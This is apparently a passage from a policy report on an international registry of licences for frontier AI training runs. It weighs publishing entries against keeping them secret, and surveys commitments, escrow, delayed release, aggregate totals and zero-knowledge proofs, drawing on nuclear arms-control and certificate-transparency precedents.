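A log could give the public more warning that a powerful model is coming. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that companies may use their most capable models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Belfield argues that advance notice would help cybersecurity agencies, schools and job centres prepare, and would let outside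 testers keep staff free for when training ends. Giving notice would take developers little effort, since they already have the information.

The best argument for publishing the log is that governments can't always be trusted to act on what they know. A regulator might see an improperly issued licence and say nothing because its own government wanted the investment. Journalists and researchers could still object, but only if they can read the entry.

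### The case for secrecy

McKernon and colleagues studied a similar proposal, a national register of AI models, and recommended keeping almost all of it confidential. They worry that saboteurs and thieves could use the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model, and that details of a model's size and computing could encourage competitors to rush and neglect safety. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which restricts information on where countries keep nuclear material because it could help someone steal it. A confidential register would also be easier to set up, since companies would resist it less.

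A public licence log would let the public check only whether a particular model is on the register. This is enough for a customer who wants to know if a product is legal. It would be almost useless for finding a secret licence, because a reader would have to suspect a particular company before searching for it.

Belfield would divide the information between the public and governments. The public could learn which outside groups will test a model, and whether the company considers its security adequate. Governments would get the details of that security, and the location of the data centre if publishing it would increase the risk of an attack. He thinks publishing the dates and the amount of computing would have large public benefits and real commercial costs, but doesn't say which should take priority.

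This division has to change for a licence log, because Belfield's main example of a trusted recipient is the company's home government, and in the case of Company X that government is the one breaking the rules. Other governments, including some outside Country A's alliance, must therefore receive the full entry, and their intelligence services will presumably read it too. Keeping a field from the public would protect Company X against competitors and criminals, but not against the states most capable of sabotaging the run. Countries would have to accept that risk before joining.

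### What each side would have to show

Supporters of publication would have to show that the public can catch improper licences that governments miss or ignore. The web offers some evidence for this, since Ayer found improper Symantec certificates that paid auditors had missed, but an improper licence from a captured issuer would be harder to recognise.

Supporters of secrecy would have to show that attackers could learn something from an entry that they couldn't easily discover elsewhere. An international agency could test this before opening the log by asking analysts to name the site, starting month and approximate size of every frontier run in the coming year, using only public information. It would then compare their answers with the confidential licences. If the analysts found the right site for 80 runs in 100, publishing the sites would give away little, but if they found only 20,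 the security objection would be strong.

Until somebody runs such a test, the log should publish the issuer, developer, computing cap, legal basis and safety-case hash immediately. Participating governments should receive the site and dates at the same time, and the public should see them once the run has ended. Outsiders couldn't check during the waiting period whether the data centre was large enough or already in use, so the governments would have to. Withholding the dates wouldn't hide the timing completely. If developers always applied at the last moment, a rival could add 14 days to the date of the entry and know when training would begin. Developers who want to keep that secret should apply several months early.

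## Can a licence be logged without publishing its contents?

To keep a licence's site and dates from the public until after the run, Country A's issuer can fill those fields with a commitment, a value that fixes the hidden data without showing it. If the issuer left the fields blank, it could decide afterwards what they had said. With a commitment, anyone who later receives the data can check that nobody has changed it. Commitments are reliable and need little computation, but they can't make an issuer tell the truth or reveal anything later, so other countries should hold the hidden data from the start.

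### Why a plain hash isn't enough

A hash looks like a ready-made commitment, since nobody can work backwards from it to the document. But a rival doesn't need to work backwards. It can hash every plausible licence and see which result matches. Suppose the issuer hides the holder, the computing cap, the start date and the site, and the rival knows of 200 possible holders, 60 likely caps, 365 dates and 50 large enough sites:

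200 × 60 × 365 × 50 = 219,000,000 combinations

A machine that tests a billion hashes a second could try every possible combination in about a quarter of a second. If the issuer hid only the site and the start date, the 18,250 combinations would take 18 millionths of a second. Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues rejected hashed names for web logs for the same reason in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017). Private server names are so predictable that an attacker can find them by hashing a list of likely words.

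The remedy is to add something that nobody can guess:

Commitment = HASH(random value || field)

The issuer generates a random 256-bit number, joins it to the field, hashes the combination and publishes the hash in the log. It keeps the number and the field, which together are called the opening. To reveal the field later, the issuer gives a reader the opening, and the reader hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the log.

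A rival that guesses the right site now can't confirm it without the random number. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible numbers, so the same machine would need more than 10<sup>50</sup> times the age of the universe to try them all. The issuer also can't claim later that it logged different contents, because it would need a different opening with the same hash, which is a collision. Cryptographers call these two properties hiding and binding.

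The random number has to be long. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, describe how a state could commit to a list of its empty missile silos. They call for a long random number beside each silo's name, but the numbers in their worked example have only ten digits. With 300 silos, that gives 300 × 10<sup>10</sup> combinations. The machine could try them all in 50 minutes and recover the list of any state that copied the example exactly.

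Each field also needs its own random number. If the site and the start date shared one, opening the site would reveal the number, and a reader could then find the date in at most 365 guesses. The numbers should all have the same length, so that an issuer can't later claim that the last few digits of the number were the beginning of the field.

The safety case should also get a random number, particularly if it is a standard form with predictable answers. A thief with a stolen copy, or a journalist with a leaked one, could then not use the log to prove that the copy was genuine without also having the number.

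A field hidden from the public can still be shown to the cloud operator. Company X can include the openings in its licence file, and the operator can check them against the log before making its other checks. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for secret court orders in which technology companies make a similar check. Before handing over a user's data, the company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the order matches a commitment on a public ledger.

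### Opening entries only to inspectors

The simplest arrangement is for the issuer to publish only the commitments and give the openings to a few trusted readers. The most detailed plan for this comes from nuclear disarmament. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposes a way to break a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of talks, and North Korea feared that American bombers would use the list to find their targets if the talks failed.

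One proposal is to lay a grid over a map of North Korea, with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart. That gives 7 × 6 × 60<sup>2</sup> = 151,200 points, each with its own place in a Merkle tree. At every point, North Korea commits either to a description of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. It then hands over only the root, which would fit on a piece of paper. An outsider can't tell which points are occupied, although the proposal's estimate is only 100 to 200 sites.

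North Korea would open the sites one at a time as the talks progressed, and inspectors would visit each to see if the description was true. An entry could have layers, so that North Korea revealed the type of site first and the number of warheads only just before an inspection. The entry would also contain a random number chosen by the inspectors, which would prove that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. If the Americans suspected an undeclared site, they could give its coordinates and North Korea could prove whether it was on the list. If it wasn't, a special inspection would follow.

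The paper describes a design with a worked example but reports no tests of a working system. Its basic method would suit licences well. Country B, Country C and an international agency could receive the site and dates immediately, while the safety case went only to the agency's inspectors. These recipients could find an improper licence before the training run began. Journalists and researchers could not, and would have to rely on others to check.

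An inspector who found a bad licence could prove it to the public by releasing its opening, which anyone can check against the log. This makes whistleblowing easier but also makes leaks more damaging, since Company X couldn't dismiss a leaked site as a rumour.

### Publishing after a delay

Frankle and colleagues started from a problem in American courts. Judges issue secret orders that let the police obtain people's emails and other data from technology companies. Secrecy is necessary during an investigation but often lasts much longer. According to Just Security, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 allows judges to seal these orders indefinitely. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposals inspired their system, says courts forget many of the orders they have sealed.

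Under the proposed system, a judge would post a commitment to each order, along with the date its secrecy ends. The public could see that an order existed, ask for it on that date and check that nobody had altered it. MIT News reported in 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, though it isn't clear that any court adopted it.

For licences, the date of publication could reveal what the issuer was trying to hide. If the issuer committed in the entry to publish Company X's site on 30 April, everyone would know that the run ended on 29 April. A fixed delay, such as a year after the entry, avoids this and also stops an issuer from repeatedly postponing publication by extending the run.

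Delayed publication eventually lets anyone look for improper licences, which is its main advantage over relying on inspectors alone. But even if the issuer opened the entry the day after the training run ended, 74 days would have passed since the entry was logged. Company X would already have its model, so publication could help punish the issuer but could not prevent the training.

### Publishing only totals

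An issuer could publish the number of licences it had granted and the total computing they allowed, without describing any individual licence. The United States and Russia similarly exchanged the totals of their deployed warheads and launchers twice a year under the New START treaty, until they suspended the exchange.

Readers can check such a total if the issuer uses a type of commitment that they can add together. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest one called a Pedersen commitment. It uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, to commit to a value *m* with a random number *r*:

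*C* = *g*<sup>*m*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup>

Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them:

*C*<sub>1</sub> × *C*<sub>2</sub> = *g*<sup>*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub></sup> *h*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub></sup>

Country A's issuer could log a Pedersen commitment to each computing cap, then reveal only the sum of the caps and the sum of the random numbers used in the commitments. Anyone could multiply the commitments and check that the product matches the two sums. A large quantum computer would let a dishonest issuer pass off a false value as the committed one, but it would not reveal the committed values.

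Adding up figures from several issuers is harder, because each may want to keep its own figure from the others. Frankle and colleagues solve this for judges with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result without seeing one another's data. A judge who has issued seven orders, for example, splits that figure into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to seven, and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts. Each appeal court adds the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the 12 sums add up to the national total. The appeal courts can work out a judge's figure only if all 12 collude.

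In a simulation on one computer, the appeal courts' part of this calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. When the judges did the whole calculation among themselves, it took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Harder calculations, such as counting the judges who issued more than ten orders, took much longer, but the researchers thought this acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

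A total would show whether a country had exceeded an agreed ceiling, but it would almost never expose an individual improper licence, because Company X's 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be hidden in the sum. Totals can also reveal too much. If the issuer published a new total after every licence, readers could subtract the previous one, and if it had granted only one licence, the total would equal that licence's figure. Publishing every six months would help large issuers but not an issuer with a single customer.

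### Hiding where to look

Messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal use key transparency, a type of log that records which encryption keys belong to which user. A user can look up a friend's key and check the answer, but nobody should be able to download a list of everyone who uses the service. Plain hashes would not keep that list private, because usernames are too easy to guess.

The log uses a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with a private key. Only the log's keeper can calculate where a name belongs, but the keeper can prove to anyone who asks that the position is correct. Valsorda added one to his directory of encryption keys in fewer than 130 lines of code.

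*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, describes how a full system would work. The log stores users' keys as commitments, and the service decides who may look up which name. An outside auditor can check that the log has changed correctly without learning any names or keys, though it learns the number of changes, their order and roughly when each happened. The service can add fake entries to disguise its growth.

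In a licence log, the name might be a data centre. A regulator could ask whether anyone had licensed a training run there and receive a proof of the answer, even if the answer was no. An ordinary append-only log can't do this without showing the regulator every entry. However, a reader allowed to ask about all 50 large sites can recover the whole list with 50 questions. One solution would be to let each country ask only about data centres on its own territory. Country B would then find Company X's licence as soon as it asked about the right data centre, but the public could find nothing.

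Key transparency has two features that suit messaging but would be dangerous in a licence log. It allows fake entries, so a captured issuer could claim that any licence it didn't want to open was fake. To prevent this, the number of real licences should always be public. Key transparency also lets a service delete an opening when a user asks it to erase their data. Licence issuers should not be able to do this, because deleting the opening makes the hidden value permanently unrecoverable.

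Eskandarian and colleagues offer a simpler way to hide names in web logs. The entry for secret.example.com would show example.com but replace "secret" with a commitment. The certificate would contain the opening, so a visitor's browser could check that the commitment matched the name. The owner of example.com would tell a monitor how many private names it had registered, and any entry beyond that number would reveal a false certificate. Company X could count its own licences in the same way, but the count would expose only forgeries, not an improper licence that the company had wanted.

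### Proving that a hidden licence obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. Take the earlier rule that national issuers may approve runs of up to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on their own. Country A's issuer could keep the cap secret and prove this:

"I know a cap and a random number that produce the commitment in entry 41, and the cap is no more than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>."

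The issuer turns the rule into a long list of arithmetic equations that can be solved only if the licence complies, then computes a short proof that it has a solution. A reader who checks the proof learns that the licence is within the limit, but not by how much.

Frankle and colleagues built proofs of this kind to show that the data the police requested matched what a judge had approved. Each proof was 287 bytes long and took at most a couple of minutes to create. The police could also prove that their request matched one of up to 1,000 recent orders without saying which, and checking that proof took about a third of a second.

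Eskandarian and colleagues used the technique to catch dishonest certificate logs. In their design, a browser can prove that a log left out a certificate it had promised to include, without revealing which website the user visited. The browser does this by proving that it holds a promise from the log dated between two neighbouring entries. They estimated that on a laptop the proof would take 5 seconds to create and 2.3 seconds to check, and would be 333 kilobytes long. These figures come from running most of the protocol and estimating the rest from existing software. A licence log wouldn't need this proof, because operators don't accept promises.

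The closest recent successor is *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), in which each warhead has a "passport" that records every move, repair and change of status. The owner sends the other country a commitment to each new record and a proof that the change obeys the treaty. The proof might show that a warhead went to a permitted place and that the journey took a plausible time. The rules came from discussions with retired American officials who had worked on warhead inventories. In tests of a prototype, each proof took about 33 minutes to create, which would be no obstacle for an issuer that grants a few licences a month. Each proof was only 384 bytes long and took less than 25 milliseconds to check.

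Much of that time was spent satisfying both countries' preferences for hash functions. The prototype hashes everything with an American function and a Russian one and publishes both results. An owner who wants to change a record later would have to break both functions. But secrecy is only as strong as the weaker function, because an attacker needs to recover the data from only one of the hashes. A log shared by the United States and China would face the same trade-off.

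Perry also allows for honest exceptions. If a blizzard delays a train carrying a warhead, Russia can't prove that the journey took the permitted time. Russia instead marks the record as an exception and reveals the reason, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission. A licence that relied on an exemption could work the same way, so the public would see that a rule had been set aside even if they couldn't see the rest of the licence.

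Setting up this type of proof requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could later prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose having several institutions generate the numbers jointly, which is safe if at least one destroys its part. For licences, rival governments should all take part. Anyone with a large quantum computer could also forge proofs like Perry's, so a new system should use a different kind.

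Before the training run begins, a zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check whether a licence meets a mechanical rule without seeing its contents. It can't replace a reader who notices something odd, and like the monitors' rules, it would not detect a captured issuer that filled in the form correctly.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What stays hidden from the public | Who could find an improper licence | How late | What is lost |
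|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening to inspectors | Any chosen field | Inspectors and selected governments | Before the run | Objections from journalists and researchers |
| Delayed publication | Any chosen field, until a fixed date | Anyone | After the run | The chance to stop the training |
| Totals | Every individual licence | Usually nobody | Up to six months | The details needed to judge a licence |
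| Hidden lookup positions | Which sites or companies have licences | Readers allowed to ask about the right one | As soon as they ask | The ability to browse |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Everything except whether the licence obeys each rule | Anyone, if it breaks a mechanical rule | Before the run | Suspicions that no rule anticipates |

The best choice is still the two-stage release already proposed for the site and dates, first to governments and later to the public. Governments are less likely to ignore what they see if they know it will be published. Zero-knowledge proofs would be a useful addition if the public didn't trust any of the governments, but with so few hidden fields there would be little to prove. Totals and hidden lookups solve problems that a log with a few hundred entries mostly doesn't have.

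### When the hidden data is false

An issuer can commit to a false record. Frankle and colleagues say that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events, so they rely partly on other people to notice mismatches. If the police sent a company one request and logged a commitment to a different one, the company could tell the judge. If the police and the company colluded, they could log a consistent false story or nothing at all, and the system could do nothing about it until the evidence reached a court.

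The operator in Country B has the openings, so it would notice some lies in a licence, such as a committed site that wasn't its own building or dates that didn't match Company X's order. It couldn't tell whether the safety case was false or the legal basis was a pretext. Inspectors would have to check both, just as they would have to visit the sites on North Korea's list.

Perry assumes that the underlying records are accurate, because both countries already need good warhead inventories. A false inventory could lead to a lost weapon, and keeping a second set of records for thousands of warheads would be difficult. This argument doesn't apply to licences, because an official could easily keep two versions of a 41-line register.

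### When the issuer refuses to open an entry

Country A could log Company X's licence, wait until somebody asked to see the hidden fields, and then say it had lost the random numbers, and nobody could prove otherwise. Valsorda warns that when a log's keeper loses the original data, outsiders can't tell this apart from a refusal to show it.

The most reliable defence is to collect the openings in advance, as with the deposited safety cases. The agreement could require Country B and Country C to receive the openings and check them against the commitments before they sign the tree head. If the issuer withholds an opening, it doesn't get the signatures and the run doesn't start. This would let Country C obstruct a licence by claiming that the openings never arrived, so the issuer should be able to send them through the international agency, which could confirm delivery.

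Those governments could still decide to keep the public from ever seeing the fields. To prevent this, one of them could encrypt the openings and split the key into nine shares, one for each of nine states, so that any five could rebuild it. At least five states would then have to collude to read a licence early, and at least five would have to refuse to keep it secret permanently. Country A shouldn't be the one to split the key, because it might hand out invalid shares. The appeal courts' method of splitting numbers wouldn't work here because it needs every share, so a single state could block publication by withholding its own.

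Five states might also agree to secretly read a licence early. The rules could require them to log the request before releasing their shares, so that every authorised opening is publicly recorded. But the five could still break the rules and exchange their shares privately.

Another possibility is to open entries at random, so that an issuer never knows which ones it will have to explain. Patton and Podvig worked out a procedure for a state that promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 silos empty. The state publishes a list of 200 commitments, each containing the name of an empty silo. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects two entries, and the state opens both. The next day, it shows one of the two silos to commercial satellites, which leaves too little time to remove a missile. For the random numbers, Patton and Podvig suggest the EuroMillions lottery or a University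 of Chile service that uses earthquake readings and data from Santiago's public transport.

If the state secretly kept 150 missiles, 50 of its 200 entries would have to be false. Each demonstration would have a one-in-four chance of choosing a false entry, and four demonstrations over two years would have a 68% chance of choosing at least one. But the state could cheat by listing 50 of its empty silos twice, so that every silo it opened would be empty. Opening two entries at a time is supposed to expose duplicates, but the chance of drawing both copies of the same silo is only about 0.25%, which Patton and Podvig acknowledge is small. A zero-knowledge proof that the list contained no duplicates would be much better.

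Like sampling, random opening would work less well for licences, because a captured issuer may need to cheat only once. Suppose Country A has granted 41 licences and a random draw opens four. The chance of opening Company X's improper licence is 4 in 41, or just under 10%. If draws took place every six months and never repeated a licence, they would take nearly three years on average to reach it. Random draws would be more useful for deciding which data centres to inspect, or for checking that the states holding shares of the key could still open an entry.

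The agreement also has to say what happens when an opening is missing. The simplest rule is to treat an unopened licence as improper. Operators would stop any run that relied on it and accept no new licences from that issuer until it produced the data. This would be unfair to an issuer that had accidentally lost its files, unless the rules also required copies in other countries. If Country B, Country C and the agency all held copies, it would be very unlikely for all of them to be lost by accident.

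Automatic consequences matter because governments are often reluctant to accuse one another. Patton and Podvig point out that the same facts can lead to an accusation or a quiet settlement, depending on the politics at the time. A captured government may decide that a finished model is worth damaging its reputation or going a year without new licences. Treating refusal as a breach is therefore a much stronger threat before the training run than after it. The deadline for the fields that the operator and the other governments need should be the day the issuer asks for their signatures.
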